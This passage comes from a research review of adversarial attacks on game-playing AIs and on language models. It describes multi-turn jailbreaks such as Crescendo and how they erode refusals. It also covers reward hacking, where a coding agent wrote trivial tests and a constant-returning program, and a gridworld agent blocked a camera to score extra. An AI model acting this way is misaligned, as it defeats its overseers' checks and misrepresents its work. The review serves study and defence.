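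The second defence was nine rounds of training. In each, the researchers trained the victim against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved victim. The final victim won the great majority of games against all the adversaries it had trained against, provided it searched at least a little. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary from an early version of the original attack, using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the victim. The new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits.

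This adversary still attacked rings, but the rings had a different shape and many white and black stones around them stood one move from capture. Every adversary in the nine rounds had also used rings, varying their size, location and contents. A human who knows how to beat one variant can almost certainly beat them all, because capturing the small group inside the ring in time is enough. KataGo seems to have learned in training how to handle particular kinds of ring, but not the general idea.

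The third defence used a different network design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and combines the results, and Wu had proposed that this might explain the trouble with large rings. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It learned only from its own games, and with enough search it won two of three games against professionals.

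A retrained ring attack beat the transformer in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. On an 11-by-11 board, the researchers built a ring position that Black should win, but at 512 visits the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When they swapped one stone, which broke the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. The transformer became more vulnerable to the original adversary as training made it stronger, which is a strong argument against expecting general skill to remove the weakness. Self-play remains a likely cause, because both designs used it.

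### Would more search, higher costs or another game change the picture?

More search helps against a fixed opponent. The fresh attack's win rate against the nine-round victim fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096, and another new attack's fell from 91% to 5%. But the last adversary from the nine rounds, which had trained for longer, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. In the original study, the researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits to find a winning move. It chose a losing move in all five. KataGo would never err with unlimited search, but the adversary can build traps that no practical amount of search can solve.

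It is less clear whether the defences have increased the computation needed for an attack. The table combines figures from both Go studies. A GPU-day is one day of computation on a V100, a graphics processor that was common in AI research.

| Victim network | Latest training of the attack (GPU-days) | Total, with earlier training it built on | Wins at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defence | 2,223 | 2,223 | 97% |
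| May 2023 | 1,155 | 3,378 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 4,476 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 293 | 3,671 | 75% |

No later attack matched the original's 97% win rate, so the defence had some effect. An attacker starting from nothing would also need the total compute shown in the third column. But updating an existing attack can take much less. The last update took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the victim.

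Forecasts of how much compute an attack needs have not been reliable either. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* roughly estimated, from the training curve of the May 2023 attack, that a 90% win rate would take 10,000 GPU-days. A year later, a variant with bigger rings reached a 75% win rate in 293 GPU-days, against a network with almost five times as much training on ring positions. Tseng and colleagues suspect that chance plays a large part, because some attacks get stuck in forms that are hard to improve.

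Over the nine rounds, training the victim took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114. Learning to resist a known attack takes relatively little compute, but the defender has to find the attacks first, and an attacker needs only one that the defender missed. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks, or letting the victim keep learning while opponents probe it. The second approach would remove the frozen target that all these attacks depended on.

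The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They didn't test the larger, stronger networks that KataGo began releasing that month, so these win rates don't show how a current version would do.

Go may also be a special case, as the original study acknowledges. Rings are peculiar to the game, and one misplaced stone can decide who wins. In other ways Go should favour the defender, because the programs are far better than humans, the opponent has few kinds of action, and good play and robust play have the same goal. Evidence from other games is more limited, though Samvelyan (2024) reports in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that he found weaknesses in trained football-playing agents by placing them directly in chosen situations.

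### Legal chess moves chosen to cause errors

A study of chess allows a more direct comparison between steering towards errors and merely playing strangely. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 small language models on lists of chess moves. The models never see a board, so they have to keep track of the game from the moves alone to continue it legally. The study tests their judgement of which moves are possible. In an ordinary test, the models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time.

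In the main experiment, an opponent played White and made only legal moves. It succeeded if the model ever answered with an illegal one. Each opponent followed a different rule:

- The error-seeking opponent looked one move ahead and chose the move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply.
- The unusual opponent chose whichever legal move the model considered least likely.
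- The random opponent chose any legal move.
- The typical opponent chose the legal move that the model considered most likely.

The table shows the share of 1,000 games in which each opponent succeeded. The first model learned from 10 million random games, and the second from 16 million games between people. Both always played the move they rated most probable.

| Opponent | Model trained on random games | Model trained on human games | The same model after 30 random moves by each side |
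|---|---|---|---|
| Error-seeking | 97% | 38–39% | 86% |
| Unusual | 52% | 7% | 37% |
| Random | 67% | 11% | 50% |
| Typical | 17% | 29% | 35% |

Even a model whose moves are legal 99.9% of the time will make an illegal one in about 7% of games if it has to make 70 moves. The error-seeking opponent caused illegal moves far more often than that, and far more often than the opponents that were merely unusual or random. A developer who tested these models only with strange games would have greatly underestimated how often an opponent trying to cause errors could make them fail.

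The model trained on human games looked fairly sound at first. Balogh and Jelasity suspected this was because its games tended to stay close to familiar ones. The last column supports their suspicion, since the error-seeking opponent succeeded more than twice as often after a random but legal opening.

The contrast depends on how the model picks its moves. When the model chose among its four most probable moves instead of always taking the top one, opponents that did not seek errors succeeded almost as often as the one that did. Against the model trained on random games, the unusual opponent succeeded in 94% of games and the error-seeking one in 96%. Against the model trained on human games, the typical opponent succeeded in 62% of games and the error-seeking one in 65%.

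The chess opponent is also much simpler than the one in Go. It plans only one move ahead and gets a new attempt every turn, so it may succeed more by making many separate attempts than by gradually approaching a bad position. The failures are easy to catch because any chess program can reject an illegal move before it counts, while no such rule identifies a losing move in Go.

Another possible warning came from the chess models' internal activations. Balogh and Jelasity trained a simple decoder to read the position of the pieces from each model's last layer. In one experiment, the opponent chose its moves to confuse this decoder. Even then, when the model trained on human games made an illegal move, the move was illegal on the decoded board about 81% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the model makes little use of this information when choosing a move, but a monitor could use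 it.

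## Conversations led turn by turn to a refused answer, 2024 to 2026

The chess models that could be led into illegal moves had only the list of earlier moves to work from. A chatbot similarly bases each answer on the conversation so far, including its own replies, and multi-turn jailbreaks exploit this. These attacks often succeed, but it is less clear whether the gradual path helps or the attacker just gets more attempts.

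### How earlier turns affect the next answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on all the text before it. When a user sends a message, the model processes the whole conversation, including the developer's instructions and its own earlier replies. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, write this as

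r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1})

Here q_t is the user's message at turn t, r_t is model M's reply, and H_{t−1} is the history of earlier messages and replies. The new message and reply then join the history, which serves as the state.

The user writes only the messages, but the replies respond to them, so the user influences the whole conversation history. The user can also refer to a reply without repeating it. For example, a message such as "and the second one?" can't be understood without the earlier turns.

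Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. If most training examples state their aim in a single message, a model may learn to recognise little beyond that kind of message. Zhang and colleagues note that many safety mechanisms work best when one turn makes the harmful aim explicit. A long conversation can reach the same content without such a turn, much as the agent in the worked example reached state 14 when the evaluator had been trained only on states 0 to 10.

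In one way, a conversation is easier to defend than a game of Go. KataGo's ring was usually beyond saving several moves before its capture, but if all the harm in a conversation lies in the final answer, a model can still prevent it by refusing at the last turn.

Some attacks spread the harm over several answers instead. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 45 multi-turn methods and found that some divide a forbidden aim into parts that each look harmless. If the model refuses at the end, the attacker still has the earlier answers. Other methods put the parts in separate conversations, so even a monitor that checks one whole conversation can miss the aim.

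### Gradual escalation

The best-known pattern is Crescendo, which Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan described in 2024. The attacker starts with harmless-looking questions, then builds on the model's replies to move a little closer to the refused answer each time. The attacker needs only ordinary access to the chatbot and can do this by hand.

One early test of such attacks was against circuit breakers, a defence from 2024. It retrains a model so that harmful content produces internal activations very different from the original model's, which disrupts the harmful answer. Single-turn attacks that were not used in the retraining succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average. Human red-teamers, who test a system by trying to break its safeguards, got past the defence in the same year with multi-turn conversations.

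Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues later automated Crescendo against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta (*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, 2025). Across ten harmful aims, the attack succeeded 64% of the time against the original model and 54% against the version with circuit breakers, where the rate for individual aims ranged from 7% to 94%.

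These rates are approximate because the researchers found that the AI judge did not always apply their definition of success. The attacker could also withdraw a failed message and try another, so the 54% reflects extra attempts as well as gradual escalation.

The red-teamers' conversations became a public dataset of 537 attacks, each 2 to 34 turns long. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed these attacks against newer models. Against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single replay succeeded 49% of the time according to one AI judge and 51% according to another. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model from OpenAI, the two judges put the rate at 40% and 70%. The red-teamers had written their messages in response to other models' replies, so they might have succeeded more often in live conversations with these models.

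### What the history changes inside a model

To find out why circuit breakers stop so few of these attacks, Bullwinkel and colleagues examined five conversations in which they had manually obtained harmful answers. They had the model process an identical final answer after the last user message alone, then after the last two turns, and so on up to the full conversation. For each token of the answer, they recorded 4,096 activation values from one layer of the network.

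To interpret these values, they trained a classifier on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless exchanges, each with one request and one answer. It labelled more than 99% of the test tokens correctly. They appear to have split the training and test data randomly by token, so some test tokens may have come from answers the classifier had partly seen, which would inflate its accuracy.

As the researchers restored more of the conversation, the classifier tended to label fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. The largest drop usually came when they added the second-to-last turn, though one of the five conversations did not follow this pattern. With the full history, the answer lay closer to the harmless examples than to the harmful ones. When the researchers replaced the history with a direct request for the same content, the classifier labelled a considerably larger share of the tokens as harmful.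 Both the original model and the one with circuit breakers showed these effects.

Because the answer never changed, the differences must come from the context. They may explain why the model complied, but this is still a hypothesis. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each message lacks explicit harmful content, so the model stays in a "benign" region of its internal space and keeps answering. They did not test this by moving the activations back towards the harmful region to see whether the model would refuse. They also studied only successful attacks, so they could not check whether failed ones produce a smaller shift.

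The classifier may also have detected something other than harm. It was trained only on single exchanges, and the researchers acknowledge that it might respond to some other difference between those and long conversations. For example, the last message of a conversation may make little sense alone, and the network may process an answer differently when earlier text makes its subject clear.

Two further tests concerned the model's own replies. In the first, the researchers prevented the model from using its earlier replies while it processed the final answer. The share of tokens labelled harmful rose in some conversations and barely changed in others. In the second, they put the whole earlier conversation into a single user message. The classifier's results were nearly identical, and the models generally still gave the harmful answer.

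For these two models, the text of the history mattered far more than whether it arrived over several turns. In principle, a single message can contain everything a conversation would have built up, whereas a Go player can't place a finished ring on the board and has to build it through legal moves.

The steps still help the attacker in practice because the model writes the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't consider their single-message version a practical attack, since the attacker would have to write those replies. But they cite a 2024 study by Aqrawi and Abbasi that found a shorter single message can often replace a Crescendo conversation.

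### How budgets and judges change the results

The success rates of different attacks are hard to compare because studies differ in how many attempts they allow and how they define success. Zhang and colleagues tested five multi-turn attacks on the same 159 harmful aims, first with each attack's original settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the model, and then with at most 10 exchanges and no fresh starts. Separately, they compared each attack's original judge with a stricter rule that counted an attack as successful only if three AI judges all agreed.

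The table shows success rates against OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the last column giving rates against the newer GPT-5.

| Attack | Original settings | Smaller budget | Three judges | Both changes | Both changes, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74% | 79% | 65% | 67% | 18% |
| Chain of Attack | 92% | 81% | 49% | 45% | 11% |
| ActorBreaker | 65% | 31% | 43% | 19% | 11% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 87% | 79% | 18% | 18% | 8% |
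| X-Teaming | 88% | 72% | 73% | 60% | 25% |

Under the original settings, Chain of Attack came first and Crescendo fourth. With a smaller budget and a requirement that three judges agree, Crescendo came first. ActorBreaker lost more than half its successes under the smaller budget, so many of them had depended on extra attempts. Foot-in-the-Door, another form of gradual escalation, lost few successes under the smaller budget but about four fifths when three judges had to agree.

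Crescendo did about as well with the smaller budget, which suggests that it doesn't need many attempts. However, the attacker could still retry within the ten exchanges, and the study did not include single-turn attacks with the same budget.

The two most successful attacks under the stricter conditions, Crescendo and X-Teaming, write each message after seeing the model's latest reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Crescendo's method of writing messages with those of other attacks, Crescendo succeeded much less often. They suggest that responding to the model's replies may explain the difference, which would be a reason to think the path of the conversation matters.

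Judges can disagree widely even when attacks and budgets are the same. On Song and colleagues' own set of attacks, a small DeepSeek model failed 83% of the time according to Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and 27% according to GPT-4o-mini. When people checked a sample, Llama Guard had flagged 60% of the answers they considered harmless. GPT-4o-mini had missed most of the harmful ones, agreeing with people only 13% of the time.

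### The path or the number of attempts?

Suppose asking outright has an independent 12% chance of working each time. At least one of ten attempts would then succeed with probability 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or 72%. If a gradual attack succeeds in 72% of ten-turn conversations, the gradual steering might therefore have added nothing to its success rate.

Li and colleagues compared gradual escalation with asking once and with persistent retries. In the retry condition, the attacker repeated the request in slightly different words, over a conversation about as long as the escalating one.

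| Model | Asking once | Persistent retries | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

The retries helped very little, so the length of the conversation can't explain why escalation succeeded. But the retries were not independent, because the earlier refusals stayed in the history, and a model that has just refused several times may be more likely to refuse again. The attacker also didn't seriously try to disguise the request, which a skilled single-turn attacker would have done.

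The judge may also have widened the gap. The escalation method was Foot-in-the-Door, and its success rate on GPT-4o fell from 87% to 18% in Zhang and colleagues' test when three judges had to agree. Gradual escalation probably produces many answers that are only related to the target, and a lenient judge might count them as successes.

Li and colleagues' second comparison kept the number of turns equal and varied the questions before the final request. These questions became steadily more harmful, came in random order, or stayed mild throughout. The final success rates were 82%, 48% and 46% respectively on Llama-3, and 96%, 24% and 96% on Vicuna-7b, an older open model.

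The number of turns was the same, so the content of the history must have made a large difference for these models. But Li and colleagues' general claim that steady escalation works best is too broad. Mild questions worked just as well on both Vicuna models, as did random order on Mistral. For several other models the gaps were small, and the rates appear to be based on only 50 requests per model.

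At first sight, *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) is evidence against gradual steering. It reports 15 conversations of up to ten rounds, in which an AI attacker pursued five harmful aims against each of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attacker succeeded in four conversations, three times in the first round and once in the second. In the other eleven, the models had mostly settled into firm refusals by rounds six to ten.

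The early successes needed no gradual path, and later rounds rarely added any. If each later round had offered the same 20% chance of success as the first, about 87% of the twelve remaining conversations would have succeeded within nine more rounds, but only one did. Like Li and colleagues' retries, this suggests that repeated attempts achieve little while earlier refusals remain in the history.

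The study is a weak test of gradual escalation, though, because Owiredu-Ashley's attacker had trained on single-turn examples and tended to drift from its aim in longer conversations. The sample is also tiny, so four successes in 15 are compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 55%.

Song and colleagues replayed the same scripted conversations up to ten times, starting from the beginning each time. In one set, the share of conversations that succeeded at least once against GPT-4.1-mini rose from 58% after one attempt to 93% after ten. A study that allows ten attempts can therefore report a much higher success rate than one that allows a single attempt, even if both use the same attack.

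Still, repeated attempts raise the success rate much less than they would if they were independent. The red-teamers' conversations succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini 40% of the time on the first attempt, according to Llama Guard, and 56% within ten. With independent attempts, the rate within ten would have been 99%. Evidently some conversations almost always work and others almost never do, so a 12% success rate for direct requests would probably not grow in ten attempts to the 72% expected if they were independent.

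Song and colleagues also compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks with the same harmful aims. The multi-turn attacks succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In one category of harm where single-turn attacks did poorly, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by about 45 percentage points.

However, this comparison favours the multi-turn attacks. The researchers built their collection by keeping conversations that succeeded against several models and rewriting or discarding the rest. A separate system wrote the single-turn attacks, which were not selected this way. Some of the multi-turn attacks' lead must come from this difference in selection, but the published comparison doesn't show how much.

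In *SafeDialBench*, Cao, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on more than 4,000 conversations of 3 to 10 turns in English and Chinese. In conversations that used false arguments to justify a harmful answer, safety scores fluctuated for the first three turns and fell markedly after the fourth. Gradual changes of topic, which are closer to Crescendo, were among the least effective of the seven attack types.

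The fall after turn four fits the idea that the conversation history gradually weakens a model's judgement, but the later questions were also more dangerous, because people had written each conversation to move towards an unsafe answer. The study didn't ask the later questions without their history. The earlier replies also came from other models, not the tested one.

Cao and colleagues' overall success rates also depend on the number of attempts, because each conversation receives the score of its worst turn. If each turn had an independent 10% chance of an unsafe answer, 27% of three-turn conversations would fail, compared with 65% of ten-turn ones. Their turn-by-turn results avoid this problem.

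Together, these studies make it unlikely that the number of attempts alone explains the success rates. The comparison with equal numbers of turns is the best evidence that the conversation history matters, and the representation study offers a plausible mechanism. No one yet knows how much of a typical success rate comes from the history, because budgets, judges and the choice of conversations can each change the rate by tens of percentage points.

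### An experiment that would separate the two explanations

A direct test would give two attackers the same harmful aims and the same number of messages. One would escalate within a single conversation. The other would start a new conversation for every message, so the model would see no history, but the attacker could still use earlier replies to improve the next attempt. The same judges would score the model's answers without knowing which attacker had obtained them.

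If both attackers succeeded equally often, the number of attempts would be enough to explain multi-turn jailbreaks. If the first did better, the difference would measure how much the history helps. The second attacker would have to be barred from pasting earlier exchanges into a new message, since that would restore the history. A third condition, with an equally long history about unrelated harmless subjects, would show whether length alone weakens refusals.

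This test would need roughly 350 independent requests per condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 70% success rate from a 60% one. Using the same requests in every condition could reduce that number. None of the studies above ran this test. Li and colleagues kept the history in both conditions, and Zhang and colleagues controlled the budget and judges but compared only multi-turn attacks.

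The result would matter for monitoring because a gradual attack may never trigger a refusal. An attacker who relies on many attempts usually gets refusals, which a provider could count across an account's conversations to raise an alarm before an attempt succeeds. To catch a gradual attack that triggers none, the provider would need a monitor that can recognise where a conversation is heading from messages that look harmless individually.

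### Frontier models in 2026

Newer models seem to resist these attacks better, judging by GPT-5's lower rates in the table. But Zhang and colleagues caution that results for commercial models can also reflect separate safeguards, such as classifiers that block unsafe answers. Open models, which anyone can download, may lack these safeguards. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) found multi-turn attacks highly effective against all the open models it tested.

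In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer trajectories. Anthropic reported less change in its recent system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's safety evaluations. Claude Sonnet 5 performed about as well overall as Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic had updated part of its multi-turn testing to reflect new attack methods, which makes comparisons over time harder.

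According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Developers need both kinds of test, because either one alone would have given an incomplete picture of how the model had changed.

Conversations can also go wrong without an attacker, for example when a user becomes increasingly distressed. *Section 8*, an independent summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded appropriately 94% of the time in multi-turn tests about suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 4.6. The summary attributes the gain to updated graders, so the figures don't show how much the model's behaviour improved.

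## Reward hacking over several steps and shorter planning horizons, 2025 to 2026

In a multi-turn jailbreak, the user chooses the series of steps. An agent can also learn such a series if its training rewards the outcome of a whole task. Coding agents now work for hours at a time, and a developer who scores only the finished program also rewards whatever earlier steps raised that score. In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a training method that stops rewarding an agent for setting up a hack in advance. The method can reduce performance, and it does not prevent some kinds of steering.

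### When a hack needs more than one step

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-step from multi-step reward hacking. In a single-step hack, one undesired action receives a high reward, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken belief. A multi-step hack requires a combination of at least two steps. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response it could react to, so a long program written in one go is one step, while two short messages with a reply between them are two.

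The researchers expect multi-step hacks to be much harder to detect. There are more possible sequences of actions than single actions, and an early action can damage the evidence that the overseer (the person or model that gives the reward) will use to judge later ones. The problem they emphasize most is that training can find strategies that no human understands and that lead to situations no human has seen.

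Their example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an account by David Silver, who was there with the AlphaGo team. The move broke a rule that Go players learn as children, and some people thought the operator had made a mistake. It was brilliant, and the rules of Go left no doubt about who had won. If the reward is imperfect, an equally baffling action may be brilliant or exploit an error in the reward, and an overseer may be unable to tell which.

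### Why a better reward is rarely enough

One response is to look for a stand-in reward that is safe to optimise, but such rewards hardly exist. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* for agents that may use any stochastic policy, meaning one that can choose its actions at random with set probabilities. Two rewards are then unhackable (they never rank two policies in opposite order) only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

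A cleaning robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each, but rewards the robot only for the attic and bedroom. Skalse and colleagues show that this proxy reward is safe if the robot makes a fixed choice for each room. It can fail if the robot chooses at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, averages 0.5 points on both the proxy and the owner's true reward. One that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so it scores lower on the proxy despite being better for the owner.

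The proof is simplest for policies that can choose at random between two plans at the start and then follow the chosen plan throughout. Suppose two rewards never rank any two policies in opposite orders, and neither gives every policy the same value. Some policy is then best under both rewards, and another is worst under both. Following the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise can produce any value in between. Take any third policy, and let α be the λ that matches its value under the first reward and β the λ that matches it under the second. If α and β differed, setting λ halfway between them would give a mixture that beats the third policy under one reward and loses to it under the other. So α and β are equal for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

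The problem remains even among policies that the stand-in already rates as nearly optimal. The definition is very strict, though, because it counts any disagreement, however small, over any pair of policies, however unlikely training is to find them. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. They conclude that, in practice, developers have to restrict the possible policies or limit the optimisation.

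### Immediate reward plus approval

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, limits the optimisation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

reward now + expected sum of future rewards

With MONA, it learns to maximise

reward now + approval

Approval is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing what happens next, of how much an action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, because it gets approval for opening a file now if the overseer sees why the file will be useful in an hour. An action that helps later for reasons the overseer can't see gets no extra approval.

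The overseer therefore only has to recognise useful plans, not bad ones. Ordinary training can also reward each step, but it adds these rewards up, so an agent may still accept a slightly smaller reward now to set up a hack that gives a larger one later.

Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could get more reward by using its action to control that quantity. To find these incentives, they draw a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to everything it directly affects. Everitt and colleagues had already shown that the incentive exists exactly when a path of arrows leads from the action, through the quantity, to a reward that counts towards the choice of that action.

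In ordinary training, an action affects the next state and, through it, every later state in the task. Each state affects a reward, and all of these rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. With MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count, so influencing later states does not increase anything the agent is trained to maximise. The same change would remove a recommender's incentive to shift its users' tastes to get more clicks later.

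The theorem fails if approval depends on what actually happens after an action. If the overseer waits for the result before approving, the action can then affect the approval through the later states. In the extreme case, the overseer watches the whole task and passes the final reward back to each step, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

There are many options in between. The most cautious overseers approve an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better for overseers to judge how useful the action would be if the agent carried on, without seeing what the agent goes on to do. They warn against using a prediction market to make this judgement, because traders might notice that a hack will score well and raise its price without telling anyone why. In their experiment on encoded reasoning, ordinary training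 taught a model to hide forbidden information in its own notes, while MONA did not. The hack returned when approval came from simulating the rest of the task.

### An agent that writes its own tests

In the first of their two other experiments, the agent, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a description of a short Python problem and writes ten tests for it. In a second step, it writes a program, which is run on those tests. Another copy of the model rates whether each test is valid and correct but does not check whether the tests cover the problem well. The rating counts for a tenth as much as the score for the program.

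The program earns up to 1 point, depending on the share of tests it passes, and loses 0.002 points per character. For typical programs this penalty is 0.2 to 1 point, so a shorter program can score much higher. The researchers trained the agent ten times with each method on 649 problems and set aside another 500 for evaluation. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the program's later score.

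After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was hacking heavily. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, it more often wrote a program that returned a constant, which passes ten copies of one test. The agent trained with MONA sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

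The hack requires both steps. An easy test earns little reward by itself, and a program that returns a constant fails a varied set of tests. The overseer found nothing wrong with the first step because the tests were correct.

After 300 to 400 training steps, the ordinary agent's programs still looked reasonable, but its tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalising words, it tested only single words or an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. A developer who tracked the variety of the tests might have noticed the hack before it showed in the scores, but would have had to know that variety mattered.

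The result has limited generality. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve with training. The rating didn't reward either agent for varied tests, so the MONA agent's more varied tests presumably reflect habits from the model's earlier training. MONA didn't reward the model for abandoning those habits, but it would also have given a model with poor habits little reward for improving.

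### A blocked camera

The other experiment is a game on a 4-by-4 board that has a hole in the bottom left corner and two boxes. A camera at the right-hand end of the bottom row points at the hole, and the game ends when the camera detects a box going in, or after 50 moves. The agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The designers want only one box in the hole, so their own scoring, which the agent never sees, subtracts a point for a second box instead of adding one.

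Suppose the boxes stand side by side in the middle of the third row, just above the bottom row, and the agent is directly above the right-hand box. The agent pushes a box by walking into it. Its first move pushes the right-hand box down into the bottom row, where the box blocks the camera's view of the hole.

This move is harmless in itself, since one of the shortest honest routes also begins with it. On that route, the agent then walks round to the right of the box and pushes it left twice, into the hole. Nothing else blocks the camera's view, so the camera detects the box going in and the game ends. The five moves earn 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

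The hack differs from the second move on. The agent leaves the first box in front of the camera, pushes the other box to the left edge, walks round above it and pushes it down into the hole. This also takes five moves, so the agent again has 0.95, but the first box blocks the camera's view and the game continues. The agent then goes back and pushes the first box into the hole, which takes six more moves. Its total is 2 − 0.11 = 1.89, while the designers' score is 1 − 1 − 0.11 = −0.11.

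The table compares the two choices at the second move. In the experiment, ideal approval was the score that an agent following the designers' wishes could still get from the next position. This score is 0.97 on the honest route, with three moves left, and 0.95 after the agent pushes the other box, because finishing honestly would then take five moves.

| Second move | Ordinary objective | MONA objective |
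|---|---|---|
| Walk round to the first box | 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 | −0.01 + 0.97 = 0.96 |
| Push the other box | 2 − 0.10 = 1.90 | −0.01 + 0.95 = 0.94 |

The ordinary objective favours the hack by 0.94 points. The starting position matters little, because even a hack that used all 50 moves would earn 1.5 points, while an honest game always earns less than 1. MONA favours the honest move, but only by 0.02, so a small error in the approval could reverse the choice.

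MONA removes the reward for setting up the hack but still rewards the last step. If one box were already in the hole and the other were a single push away, a MONA agent would make that push because it would earn an immediate point.

The example shows how hard it is to time an alarm. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever a box blocked the camera would also raise one on the honest route. A second sensor inside the hole would detect an unseen box at move five, six moves before the second box goes in, and the agent could still stop at any point until then.

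*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the original researchers' released data. Neural-network agents trained in the ordinary way hacked 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and ideal approval, they hacked 0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training with an agent that always hacked, and the agent unlearned the hack. This matters because a short-sighted agent might avoid a hack merely by never discovering it.

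The researchers also tried intermediate versions, in which the agent counts real rewards for the next few moves and relies on approval after that. Longer horizons led to more hacking but also helped the agent succeed when the approval was noisy. When the researchers changed the game so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the hack required more moves and longer horizons became safe. To choose a horizon this way, a developer would have to know the length of the shortest hack, which nobody knows in a realistic task.

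### What MONA costs and what it leaves open

A method that rewards only plans an overseer can appreciate will miss some excellent ones. Farquhar and colleagues accept that AlphaGo's famous move would have been difficult, if not impossible, to learn this way. But the agent can still exceed human level. They prove that if approval equals the value of each next state under an expert's policy, perfect MONA training produces an agent that earns at least as much reward as the expert. The agent improves on the expert by choosing the best action at each step, assuming the expert's policy would be followed afterward. If approval instead reflects the value of each next state under the best possible policy, the agent becomes optimal.

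These theorems assume accurate approval, which is hard to provide for long tasks. In 2025, the researchers didn't recommend MONA for existing systems, because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacks before the hacks caused catastrophic harm. They proposed it mainly for more capable future systems, or for cases where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable.

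MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming experiment, an agent could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. An agent that writes and runs a long script in one step can carry out a whole scheme inside it. Developers can make steps small enough for the overseer to judge, but very short steps require many more judgements, and the overseer then has to assess how much each tiny action will help much later.

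The approval is also an evaluator, with its own error region. Under the control-incentive theorem, the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives now, for example by making an action look more useful than it is. An agent trained on approval could therefore learn to persuade instead of being useful.

This problem is most serious for gradual drift. In the earlier example, where the agent walks from state 0 to state 20, an overseer who relied on the evaluator's rising estimate would approve every step, including the harmful ones after state 10. MONA works only when some step toward a bad state looks pointless or counterproductive to the overseer, so it gives no protection when every step looks like an improvement.

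Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a short horizon doesn't guarantee good behaviour even if training is perfect. An agent may happen on the first part of a hack because that part also looks good in the short term. A model may also have goals from other parts of its training and pursue them over many steps without any reward for doing so.

Developers could also accidentally restore the long-term incentive. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues on hidden incentives, learners trained only on immediate reward still became far-sighted when a second process compared their results and copied the most successful learners. A company that trained several models with MONA and kept the one with the highest total score could select for successful multi-step hacks in the same way. The theorem covers the training of a single agent and does not apply to this kind of selection.

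### Approval from a learned model

The near-perfect result in the camera game used approval calculated from the designers' own scoring, which no real overseer has. In March 2026, Heath tested what happens when the approval has to be learned from examples.

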